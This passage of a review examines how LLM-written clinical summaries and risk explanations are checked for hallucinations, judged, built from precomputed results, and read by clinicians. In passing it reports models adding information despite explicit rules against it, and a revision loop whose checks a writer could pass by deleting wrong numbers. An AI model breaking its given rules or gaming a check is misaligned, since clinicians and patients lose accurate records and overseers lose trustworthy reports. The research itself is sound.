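A patient record would be a harder test than a guideline, which is meant to be consistent and up to date. "Creatinine 1.1", a real quotation from the kidney patient's check-up, would seem to prove that his kidneys are working normally. A quotation can also omit a word that changes its meaning. "Evidence of pneumonia" exactly matches part of "no evidence of pneumonia", and a judge that sees only the quotation can't detect the missing "no". The reader therefore needs the date of each quotation and the sentence it came from.

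Links from a summary to the source notes can provide that context. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot study in which doctors who used linked summaries of heart failure patients' records often reviewed the records faster without losing accuracy.

### Should a checker allow clinical inference?

The measured error rate depends heavily on how much inference the standard allows. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by the research group of the company Augnito, tested two standards on notes that a language model had written from 100 conversations between doctors and patients. The strict judge counted anything not stated directly in the conversation as a hallucination, which gave an average rate of 35.2%. The second judge also accepted paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could consult medical reference sources. This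 gave a rate of 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

Part of that fall comes only from correcting errors in the test. The strict judge rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because he had used its brand name, Zestril. Both follow from the conversation, so even a strict standard should accept them.

The main dispute is about inferred claims, such as the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease. The patient had burning pain after meals, had taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months, and thought his father had had ulcers. The doctor ordered a test for a bacterium that causes ulcers but never named a diagnosis. Augnito's researchers argue that a clinical note is supposed to include interpretation of what the patient says, and that penalising inference would teach models to leave out useful reasoning. Flagging every inference also wastes the attention of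 the doctor who reads the flags.

The same example also supports strict checking. The note lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "probable", although there were no test results yet. The second judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the conversation contains no vital signs. The note also gives the patient a smoking history of 15 pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years), although he said only that he had smoked for about 15 years. At two packs a day, the figure would be 30. Once such guesses are in the record, the next doctor and the next checker will read them as facts.

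*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) prints a stricter judge prompt. A claim that the reference doesn't mention counts as not addressed, even if it is plausible. The prompt also treats certainty as part of the claim, so a text that states a doctor's suspicion as fact contradicts the source.

The strict standard suits explanations of laboratory values, risk scores and other source data, because readers assume that each statement comes from the data. It also suits drug doses and allergies, where a guess can do immediate harm. *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns* applied this standard to explanations of risk predictions. If a text said that a patient had reported being homeless, the evaluators checked that this was in the notes and not inferred from demographic data.

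Allowing inference makes more sense for the assessment in a draft note, provided that the doctor who saw the patient will read and sign it. A checker could also label inferred claims separately, so that "probably an acute kidney injury" would count as neither a recorded fact nor an invention. Until studies agree on a standard, their error rates are hard to compare. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, notes that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

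### Grading errors by possible harm

An error rate also counts all errors equally. An unsupported "his" is usually harmless, whereas "no history of kidney disease" could lead a doctor to prescribe too high a dose. Asgari and colleagues, who found the 1.47%, had two doctors check every sentence of GPT-4's notes on practice consultations. The team called an error *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They then rated the risk of major errors by combining how often they occurred with how much harm they could do, as in safety assessments of medical devices. The scale of harm runs from inconvenience to the death of several patients.

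Omissions were less likely than hallucinations to be major (16.7% were), but there were so many more of them that the notes had 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A checker that looks only for unsupported statements would have missed more than three-quarters of the major errors. The severity grades are doctors' judgments of what could happen, not records of harm to patients. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product they were improving.

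### Language models as judges

Hospitals use language models as judges because review by clinicians is slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a judge that largely agreed with doctors' scores and took 22 seconds to score a record summary, compared with about 10 minutes for a doctor. Finding individual errors is harder. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an audit of 606 flags that a checker raised on answers about heart disease found that 284 (47%) were real hallucinations and 235 (39%) were the checker's mistakes. Most of the rest came from differences between guidelines.

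Disagreement between model judges can show which verdicts a person should check. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) compared three models' verdicts on patient records with a clinician's. When all three models agreed, their verdict matched the clinician's in all 46 cases. When they split two against one, the majority verdict matched in 18 of 24. The clinicians worked from evidence that the models had selected, so they could have missed whatever the models missed. With only 46 cases, the true error rate when all three models agree could still be about 6%.

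A sample checked by clinicians can correct a judge's count, provided that it includes claims the judge passed. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 claims. Doctors check 50 of the flagged claims and find 30 real errors, then check 200 of the other 900 and find 4. The estimated number of errors is

$$100\times\frac{30}{50}+900\times\frac{4}{200}=60+18=78$$

The judge's own count was 100. The estimate of 18 missed errors is uncertain because finding 4 in a sample of 200 is compatible with about 5 to 45 among the 900. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used 15 cases reviewed by a clinician to correct an automatic score for a system that matches patients to trials. With so few cases, the corrected score of 80.9% had a 95% interval from 56.0% to 95.0%.

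A checked sample can also set the judge's threshold. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, have a judge rate each sentence of a summary five times, and flag it if the average support is too low. To choose the cut-off, they try different values on *n* summaries with known errors and count the number *k* that still contain an unflagged hallucination. They use the cut-off with the fewest flags that satisfies

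$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the acceptable share of summaries with a missed hallucination. With 99 checked summaries and α = 0.15, *k* can be at most 14. For α = 0.01, a hospital would need at least 99 checked summaries and a cut-off that missed nothing in any of them. The guarantee holds on average for new summaries of the same kind. It doesn't cover a particular patient or a particular group of patients.

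At α = 0.15, the method flagged 8% to 24% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinated ones. But GPT-5 labelled the "known errors", so the guarantee applies to hallucinations as labelled by GPT-5. On 46 documents labelled by clinicians, the method flagged 88% of the sentences they considered hallucinated. A hospital could use clinicians' labels instead, as Bedi and colleagues suggest, though clinicians disagree with each other. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged the same medical claims using the same research abstracts, and their agreement remained low after several rounds of feedback.

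Omissions are harder to control. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges detected omissions more reliably when they first listed the facts from the conversation than when they compared the conversation directly with the note. Bedi and colleagues applied a similar guarantee to omissions by marking source sentences that seemed important and missing from the summary. In the two datasets of hospital stays, they marked 62% and 66% of the source text, so a doctor would have had to reread most of the record to check what the summary had left out.

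## Building a system that computes first and writes second

Checks on a finished text miss some errors, and to check it against a whole record, a doctor may have to reread most of the notes. A hospital can prevent many errors by having ordinary software calculate the results before the language model writes about them, and by limiting what the model may add. For the invented kidney patient, the software would produce the predicted risk of 33%, the baseline of 18% and the table of contributions.

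### Four ways to turn results into sentences

The most predictable design is a fixed template, in which a program fills gaps in sentences that a person wrote beforehand:

> The model predicts a 33% risk of acute kidney injury, compared with a baseline of 18%. Creatinine (2.1 mg/dL) and age (71 years) both raised the prediction, with creatinine contributing the most of any factor and age the second most.

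Blood pressure and statin use would get similar sentences. Each of the four features can raise or lower the prediction, so a doctor who approves eight sentences and the opening has seen everything the system can write. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, experts rated templates well above a language model for correctness. But a template repeats the same mistake every time. If the hospital records a missing urea nitrogen as 0, every untested patient will read that a urea nitrogen of 0 lowered the prediction. A template also can't answer a follow-up question that nobody planned for.

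A language model that receives only the computed results writes more naturally. It doesn't have to calculate anything or guess which features mattered, but it can still reverse a sign or invent a reason.

Software can also insert the numbers after the language model has written the prose. The model writes "Creatinine, at {value}, {direction} the prediction", and a program fills the gaps and rejects any draft in which the model wrote a number itself. This prevents a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL from being reported as 1.2, but the model could still write "a reassuring creatinine of {value}" because it chooses the words around the number. The program could also supply words such as "high" and "normal", but the more words it supplies, the more the text becomes like a template.

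Finally, a language model can write and run its own code. This suits questions nobody anticipated, but it leaves the choice of data and analysis to the model.

| Design | Prevents | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | Miscopied values, reversed signs, invented reasons | Faults in the template or the results, unplanned questions |
| Language model given computed results | Miscalculation, guessing which features mattered | Reversed signs, invented reasons, omissions |
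| Numbers inserted after writing | Miscopied and invented numbers | Wrong words around a correct number |
| Language model that writes and runs code | Slips in arithmetic | Wrong data, wrong analysis, wrong interpretation |

### Correct code for the wrong question

Code can run without an error and still count the wrong thing. Suppose a doctor asks what share of patients have a high creatinine, and the table has one row per test. Ten patients had one normal test each, and one very ill patient had ten high ones. Code that counts rows gives 10 out of 20, or 50%, but the correct share is 1 patient out of 11, or about 9%.

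*ProCARE* (2026), a system for studies that use routine patient data, lists several things that code must preserve. One is the *grain* of the analysis, meaning what each row represents, which was the source of the error in the count of tests. Another is the point in time from which the analysis looks forward. If the code takes a patient's highest creatinine of the whole stay instead of the first, a "prediction" of kidney injury will use data from the injury itself.

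The language model can also misinterpret a correct result. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are over 70. Of the 100 patients who develop kidney injury, 60 are over 70. The code correctly returns 60% as the share of injured patients who are over 70, but the language model writes that a patient over 70 has a 60% risk of kidney injury. The actual risk is 60 out of 400, or 15%. This mistake is less likely if the code returns "60 of the 100 injured patients were over 70" instead of a bare percentage.

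*ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often current models get clinical analyses right. Its 126 tasks use real hospital data, including tables, notes, heart tracings and X-rays. In one task, the model has to predict whether a patient will deteriorate, using only evidence from the first 24 hours of the admission. The models also had to submit their intermediate files so that a program could check which patients, hospital stays and time windows they had used.

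The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, completed 86.4% of the tasks and gave the right final answer in 54.0%. Only 37 of its 68 correct answers, or 29.4% of all tasks, also had a valid analysis. The other 31 would have looked fine to a doctor who saw only the result.

Ten weaker set-ups, built on GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, mostly failed to link data to the right hospital stay or examination. Of 1,010 runs, 89.0% used the right patient's data, but only 5.8% also linked it to the right stay or examination. For the kidney patient, this mistake could mean using a creatinine result from an earlier admission.

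These percentages don't apply to ordinary clinical questions, because the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for earlier systems. The checks are also strict, and the ten set-ups gave no correct answers on 16 of the 20 types of task. All ten scored zero on the intensive care tasks, but GPT-5.6 Sol answered 61.3% of them correctly, so those tasks were at least solvable.

### What happens when the statistics come first

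In *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) compared models that had only Python with models that also received ready-made statistics. They planted patterns in public, non-medical tables so that they knew the right answers and the models couldn't have memorised them. In one table, they made the outcome peak at a middle value of one feature, then asked the models to identify the feature and the value.

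With only Python, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faults in the data, such as which label meant "missing". On questions about how features affect the outcome, they averaged 41.9%, ranging from 18.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 71.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models ready-made summaries and fitted effects raised that average to 68.0%.

The wording of the question also mattered. With Python alone, the models correctly answered 51.0% of questions about effects when the questions used statistical terms, but 32.8% when they used everyday business language. The ready-made statistics raised these scores to 70.8% and 65.1%, narrowing the gap. Doctors and patients rarely name the statistical test they want, which is a good reason to compute a standard set of results first. The benefit may shrink as models improve, since GPT-5.6 Sol gained only about 6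 points.

A fixed procedure isn't always better, though. In *ASCENT*, Ziletti, D'Ambrosi and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions that test for known errors in drug research, and compared a fixed pipeline with *agents*, language models that choose their own steps. With capable models, the agents took longer but were more accurate, by an average of 27 percentage points on databases in their original format and 20 points on standardised ones. An agent therefore seems the better choice for a researcher with a new question. A hospital that explains the same risk score thousands of times doesn't need an agent's flexibility, which only adds ways for the explanation to go wrong.

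A middle way is for a language model to write code that people check once and then reuse. *CodeClinic* (2026) tests whether models can write libraries of such code for patient records, with 260 tasks covering 63 clinical concepts. A statistician could review a function for "first creatinine of this admission" once, and every later explanation could use it.

### A writer, an evaluator and a critic

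Even with correct results in the prompt, a language model makes mistakes in the prose. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens tested a loop that finds these mistakes and sends the text back. They started with 100 narratives written by an older DeepSeek model, 20 for each of five datasets. To leave room for improvement, they chose the worst of four sets of narratives. The first check flagged 31 narratives, including 5 about diabetes and 8 about stroke.

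The loop has up to four roles. The *writer* receives the SHAP table, its previous text and any feedback, and revises the text. The *evaluator* runs the claim-by-claim check against that table. For the faulty text about the kidney patient, it would report that the text gives creatinine the wrong rank and value. The *critic* adds the correction, which in this case is that creatinine ranks first and has a value of 2.1. An optional fourth agent suggests how to make the prose flow better.

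The simplest design has only a writer and an evaluator. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the number of narratives with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. One diabetes narrative still had errors, but no stroke narratives did. The starting count was 30 instead of 31 because the evaluator assessed one stroke narrative differently on this run.

| Language model in every role | Evaluator only | With a critic | With a critic made of fixed rules | With a critic and the agent for smooth prose |
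|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

The table shows how many of each model's 100 narratives the evaluator still flagged after two revisions. DeepSeek, Mistral and Llama needed the critic to supply the right answer, but Claude and GPT-5 could usually find it in the SHAP table. The slightly higher counts for these two with a critic don't mean much, since He and Martens found that many of the remaining flags on Claude's narratives were misreadings by the evaluator. A critic that used fixed rules did about as well as one that used a language model, so a hospital can use the cheaper fixed-rule critic.

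The agent for smooth prose undid most of the improvement. With Claude, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. This agent read the narrative without the SHAP table, so it couldn't check whether its advice would introduce errors. In a narrative about credit, for example, it suggested moving a negative factor after all the positive ones.

Suppose the kidney patient's blood pressure had contributed −0.60, which would rank it second, between creatinine and age. A text reads better if it first covers creatinine and age, which both raised the risk, but the evaluator would probably count two rank errors because age comes second and blood pressure third. A reader might not be misled at all if the text said that blood pressure made the second-largest contribution.

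Some of the agent's other suggestions were worse, such as reversing a feature's direction to fit common sense. This design also kept revising narratives that had already passed, which gave the writer more chances to introduce errors. The number of flagged stroke narratives fell from 7 to 3, then rose to 9. Editing for style first and checking the facts last would be safer.

The loop can also get stuck. One narrative listed its four features in the right order but introduced the least important with "most critically". The critic's instructions were to put the sentences in the order they already had and change nothing else, so the text stayed the same. Revisions after the second rarely helped, although Llama's output improved until about the sixth.

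With Claude, the loop largely removed errors about effects with a surprising sign. For example, a first draft said that a lack of family support harmed a student's chances, although the table gave the opposite sign. The loop can catch such errors because it compares the text with the table, not with common sense. It should also correct a narrative that says asthma raised a patient's predicted risk when the table shows that asthma lowered it.

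The fall from 30 to 3 probably makes the texts look somewhat better than they are. The same check guided the revisions and scored the result, so a writer could pass by deleting a wrong number. Any error the evaluator missed also went uncounted. The evaluator extracted the reason given for each feature, but nobody scored those reasons, so a narrative could pass with an invented one.

### More sources, and more room for unsupported claims

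*NEURON* predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients with acute heart failure, using 18 measurements and codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list of medical terms. It then gives the language model each input's contribution to the prediction, along with the patient's notes, related medical terms, and clinical thresholds from the literature.

The system's 94% coverage score measures only whether a text mentions the important features. The narratives averaged 71.8% on a stricter score, which requires each feature's name, value and direction to be right. The faulty text about the kidney patient would get 89% for coverage but only one out of four on the stricter score, because age is the only feature it gets completely right.

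The 71.8% may be slightly too low. The researchers generated the narrative 30 times from the same patient data but recalculated the contributions before scoring each version, and small contributions can change sign between calculations. The 94% leaves out part of the prediction. *NEURON* turns each patient's medical codes into 32 unnamed numbers that improve the prediction a little, but no text can explain them, so the coverage score doesn't count them.

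A second language model judged the quality of the explanations, and no clinicians took part. It scored the narratives far higher than a plain list of contributions for helping a reader understand the case (0.79 versus 0.27), but almost the same for faithfulness (0.76 versus 0.75).

Some of the errors look avoidable. A program wrote the sections on values and contributions, but these went into the language model's prompt instead of straight to the reader. In some runs a small model, Gemma 3 4B, reported that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, contrary to the data. The larger model used for the main results also added outside information despite explicit rules against it. The printed summary attributes low oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs and recommends more respiratory support. The notes may support the first claim, but the contributions support neither, and the summary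 doesn't identify the source of each statement.

### An accurate explanation of a doubtful outcome

*Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support* gave its language model only each patient's feature values, the predicted risk, and each feature's contribution to that risk. The researchers then compared every narrative with the numbers by hand. They don't report how many errors they found, so the study doesn't show how well this careful procedure works.

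The study also found that how well the model predicted poor pain control depended on how it was defined. The study covered 197 patients after abdominal surgery and defined poor pain control as a pain score of at least 4 during activity after 24 hours, or any extra dose of painkiller. By this definition, 58.4% of patients had poor pain control, but only 23.9% did when the researchers counted the pain score alone. With the narrower definition, the chance that the model ranked a patient with poor pain control above one without it fell from 79.9% to 56.6%, where guessing gives 50%. The order of the most important features was almost uncorrelated with the earlier order (−0.086). A doctor could therefore read a narrative in which every contribution is correct and still learn little about who will be in pain.

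One patient's pain score fell from 5 to 2 between the fourth and eighth hours, but the model put his risk of a poor outcome at 74.9%, and the study recorded one. If he received an extra dose after the four-hour score, that dose could explain the fall in pain and also count as the poor outcome. The study has no times for these doses, so it is unclear to what extent the model predicted later events or detected something that had already happened.

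The pain study calls its feature contributions SHAP values, but it calculated each one by shuffling a single feature and recording how the prediction changed. Contributions calculated this way don't have to add up to the prediction, so a language model that describes them as parts of a total would be wrong even if it copied every number correctly.

### An order of work

For a hospital that wants to explain one risk score to many patients, these results suggest the following order:

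1. Write down the question, including the patients, the outcome, the time period and what one row of the table stands for. Have a clinician and a statistician agree on it before anyone writes code.
2. Check the data for missing values stored as zeros, mixed units, duplicates and results from the wrong admission.
3. Calculate the results with code that someone has reviewed. Save them in a small table with the baseline, the alert threshold and the number of patients behind each figure.
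4. Apply the rules for declining, described below.
5. Use templates for the values, signs and ranks. Let the language model write only the sentences that connect them, if the text needs any.
6. Check the text against the saved table after the last edit for style. Allow two revisions, and if errors remain, show the reader the template text alone.

The language model does little here, and the hospital may not need one for a score with four features. It becomes more useful when readers ask follow-up questions or need the text in simpler language. The same check should then run on every answer.

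### When the system should decline to explain

Some explanations shouldn't go out even if the prose matches the table. The simplest case is a missing or impossible input, such as a cholesterol of 0. The system should name the problem and report what it does have:

> There is no creatinine result from this admission, so the prediction can't be explained. The last result, from a check-up a month ago, was 1.1 mg/dL.

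The prediction model may also be too weak for its predictions to be worth explaining. A model that ranks patients barely better than guessing gives a doctor almost nothing to act on, and a fluent list of reasons would hide that weakness.

A model can also rank patients well but give them inaccurate probabilities. In the pain study, the method that ranked patients best had a *Brier score* of 0.259. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Giving every patient the average risk of 58.4% would have scored better, at 0.584 × 0.416 = 0.243. Correcting the method's probabilities lowered its score to 0.181. The system shouldn't quote such probabilities until someone corrects them.

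The system should be similarly cautious about small groups. If the data contain only 20 patients with a rare condition and one of them died, the 95% confidence interval for the risk of death runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The system can report "one of 20" but should not call the risk low. Jia and colleagues test this situation in their benchmark by adding a very rare group to a table and asking whether there is enough evidence to say anything about it.

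Often the system needs to decline only part of a request. If the kidney patient asks whether to keep taking the statin, the system can report the statin's contribution but should leave the treatment decision to his doctor. It can also report a contribution with a surprising sign, such as the one for asthma, but should decline to explain it.

Ordinary code should apply as many of these rules as possible, because a language model may break them when a user insists. The hospital should also record how often each rule applies, and to which patients. Patients who rarely see a doctor will more often lack an earlier creatinine result, so they will get fewer explanations. The hospital can reduce that gap by requesting results from other clinics or repeating the test, but it should not let the language model guess.

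## What clinicians and patients believe and overlook

Software checks miss some errors, so many hospitals rely on a clinician to read the text before anyone acts on it. But a patient who asks a chatbot at home is often the only person who reads the answer.

Readers can like an explanation, trust it, make better decisions with it, or detect its errors, and a good result on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A doctor may like the faulty text about the hypothetical kidney patient because it is short and clear, and may trust it enough to act on it. Neither reaction improves the patient's treatment, and the doctor provides a useful safety check only by noticing that the text gives a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 2.1.

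### Explanations that clinicians like

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, showed 32 American clinicians, most of them nurses, four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in intensive care. GPT-4's written explanations were the most popular. They were the first choice of 15 clinicians, and 18 said these explanations increased their confidence. Nobody rated them unreasonable or hard to understand.

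The clinicians' favourite kind of explanation came from GPT-4, which had not made the predictions and had no information about how they were made. It received the patient's admission note and the prediction, and listed the top reasons for and against that outcome. Another kind of explanation used the prediction model's internal weights to highlight words in the note. No clinician ranked it first, and 21 complained about irrelevant highlights, such as "of" and "with". Researchers dispute whether such weights show what drives a prediction, so the highlights may not have been faithful either. Hou and Wang screened out examples with obvious mistakes, so their survey can't show whether the clinicians would have noticed them.

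Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, asked eleven doctors to rate written explanations of predictions about this liver disease. The predictions were based on tabular data, and a program wrote the explanations from SHAP values. The average ratings were between neutral and mildly positive. The paper concludes that explanations make predictions slightly more usable, but the doctors never rated a prediction without an explanation for comparison.

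Some of the texts cited thresholds that made little medical sense. A text might say that a patient's HbA1c was "greater than 5.2%", although doctors usually consider anything below 5.7% normal. None of the doctors questioned these thresholds, although some asked about the order of the features. Babakov and colleagues suggest that the doctors read only the names of the features and whether each one raised or lowered the risk. That conclusion is based on only ten ratings of such texts. A reader with this habit would also miss a creatinine of 2.1 written as 1.2.

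The program also left out any feature that raised the predicted risk while its value was in the normal range. Hiding these surprising contributions makes a text more plausible. Babakov and colleagues also showed doctors only correct predictions, so the doctors could not have discovered that the best model was only slightly more accurate than calling every patient positive. The model was right about 75% of the time, and calling every patient positive would have been right 72% of the time, because 495 of the 684 diagnoses were positive.

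Readers can like two texts equally even when one has more errors. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a San Francisco study of 100 hospital stays, reviewers had no overall preference between the doctors' summaries and the language model's, although the model's were more likely to contain errors. In a Dutch study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers trusted the doctors' summaries more often, although they scored both kinds about equally for correctness. They didn't know who had written which, so prejudice against AI can't easily explain the difference in trust. They may have trusted the model's summaries less because those were less complete.

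### More confidence without better decisions

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether narratives that score well for quality help a reader decide. The task was energy forecasting, not medicine, and the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. An XGBoost model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the narratives from the XGBoost model's SHAP values, using a method that had scored 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for quality in the team's earlier work.

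The readers then answered questions about the forecasts, with and without a narrative. They had the SHAP values in both cases.

| Task | Correct without a narrative | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how a changed input would move the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
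| Recognise an ordinary forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from falsified inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first five rows is statistically significant. The first two rows also show how much scores can vary by chance. Without a narrative, the readers had the same information in both experiments but scored 41.7% in one and 45.0% in the other. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

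In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with a narrative, and to 3.90 when the narrative described a different week. The small increase seems to have come from the presence of a text rather than its content.

The last row is more worrying for medicine. Lukassen and colleagues changed the earlier weeks' electricity use to implausible values, such as low consumption in winter, and reran the forecast. The narratives described the resulting SHAP values faithfully, which made the bad forecasts look reasonable. If someone mistyped the kidney patient's creatinine, a grounded narrative could likewise make the resulting bad prediction look reasonable.

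Language models are poor stand-ins for doctors here, because they can read a SHAP table without help. A doctor who can't might learn more from a narrative than the models did. Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of other kinds of explanation. In one, explanations led people to accept incorrect AI recommendations more often, without improving how well people and AI performed together. In the other, people who saw SHAP or LIME explanations made less accurate decisions than people who saw only the raw data.

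Wrong advice can mislead experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, and the review notes that nobody has directly tested whether fluent text makes this effect stronger. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in which well-written but invented research abstracts convinced acute care doctors to act on them.

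### What reviewers catch and what they miss

The best evidence on error detection comes from *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint that reports a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight language model running on the hospital's own computers. Doctors reviewed the drafts before signing them. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

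| Error in the draft | Number | Removed by the doctor | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation spelled out wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

With so few errors, the true detection rates could be from about 60% to 95% for additions and 11% to 50% for abbreviations, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between them. A doctor who has just seen a child will probably notice an added symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because the abbreviation itself is in the notes. In the kidney patient's record, "ARF" could mean acute renal failure or acute respiratory failure, and either would look reasonable for a sick 71-year-old.

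The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. A hospital that counted only edits might therefore conclude that the doctors were reviewing more carefully than they were. None of the 117 final records had an error that the researchers rated as having serious consequences, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out such errors in up to about 5% of records. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups.

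Other studies found clear benefits when doctors edited AI drafts. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports a Korean study in which six doctors wrote emergency discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited AI drafts. Reviewers scored the edited notes higher than the handwritten ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85). But the unedited drafts were slightly more complete than the edited notes, so editing had also removed some useful information.

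TechTarget reports that doctors in the Stanford pilot used the AI text for 57% of discharges. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, rated about 88% of the unedited ones as having no potential for harm, and reported hallucinations in 2%. The earlier check of GPT-4's emergency summaries found hallucinations in 42%. The Stanford system used a newer model, which may explain much of the difference, but the 2% counts only hallucinations the doctors noticed.

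Even experts looking for errors find different ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, asked seven annotators with medical degrees or similar expertise to compare language models' answers with 20 published case reports. In one example, GPT-4o put a patient's history in order but left out a gastric bypass operation that was crucial to the diagnosis. One annotator noted the omission, while two others noted different problems with the timeline. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), the annotators' average agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on how risky it was.

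Kim and colleagues also ran what they describe as a survey of clinicians in late 2024, but only 23 of the 75 participants (70 of whom completed it) were doctors. The others included 29 medical researchers and 15 data scientists. Many participants had encountered medical hallucinations in tasks such as literature reviews and clinical decisions, and participants described checking other sources or asking colleagues.

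These answers show that the problem is familiar to people who use the tools, but they don't show how common it is. If half of 23 randomly chosen doctors reported something, the 95% confidence interval for all doctors would run from about 30% to 70%. People who agree to answer 31 questions about AI are also probably not typical. And participants could report only the hallucinations they had noticed.

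### How a missed error can cause harm

An ungrounded explanation can lead to harm in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action | The doctor reads a creatinine of 1.2 and prescribes a full dose of a drug that the kidneys clear | Observed in experiments where experts followed wrong suggestions. Injury to patients is inferred |
| A correct prediction rejected | The text blames age, and the doctor ignores the kidney alert because most patients on the ward are old | Inferred |
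| A flawed model kept in use | The text says that asthma raised the predicted risk, so nobody discovers that the model lowered it | Inferred for hospitals. Language models missed more bad energy forecasts when they had narratives |
| Needless alarm or reassurance | A chatbot gives a healthy person's heart an F, or tells a sick person that a result is normal | Alarming texts observed, including the ChatGPT Health grade. Wider effects on patients are inferred |

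Correct predictions that doctors reject because of a poor explanation are especially hard to study. If a kidney patient gets worse after a doctor ignores an alert, the record will show that the alert was correct and the decision was wrong, but probably not that a poor explanation led to the decision. Studies that show doctors only correct predictions with sensible explanations can't detect the problem either. A trial could randomly attach good or faulty explanations to the same correct predictions and compare how often doctors reject them.

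A flawed model could do more damage than a single bad text because the model affects every patient. If a language model wrote that asthma had the expected effect on a prediction when it had the opposite effect, every explanation would hide the flaw, and each doctor who read one would find it reasonable.

Harm to patients is hard to count because few studies follow patients after they read an explanation. The children's emergency trial measured what families understood, but not the children's later health. A patient who feels reassured and stays at home may never appear in a hospital's error reports.

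### What the FDA expects clinicians to review

American law leaves some medical software unregulated only if it is meant to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support the professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let professionals "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

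The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on January 29, explains how developers can meet the condition about review. They should describe in plain language what data the software needs, how it works, and how well it did in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should give the relevant information and point out any missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

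An ungrounded explanation defeats this review because the doctor reviews the wrong basis. A doctor who reads that age was the main reason for the kidney patient's risk can confirm that the patient is 71, agree that age matters, and accept the prediction. This feels like an independent check, but the doctor has not considered the creatinine of 2.1, which contributed most to the prediction. A missing or wrong explanation would do less damage if the doctor also had the table of contributions. The legal condition concerns what the developer intends the software to do, so a single wrong sentence would probably not turn an exempt product into a device. But a developer whose explanations are often wrong would struggle to argue that they enable an independent review.

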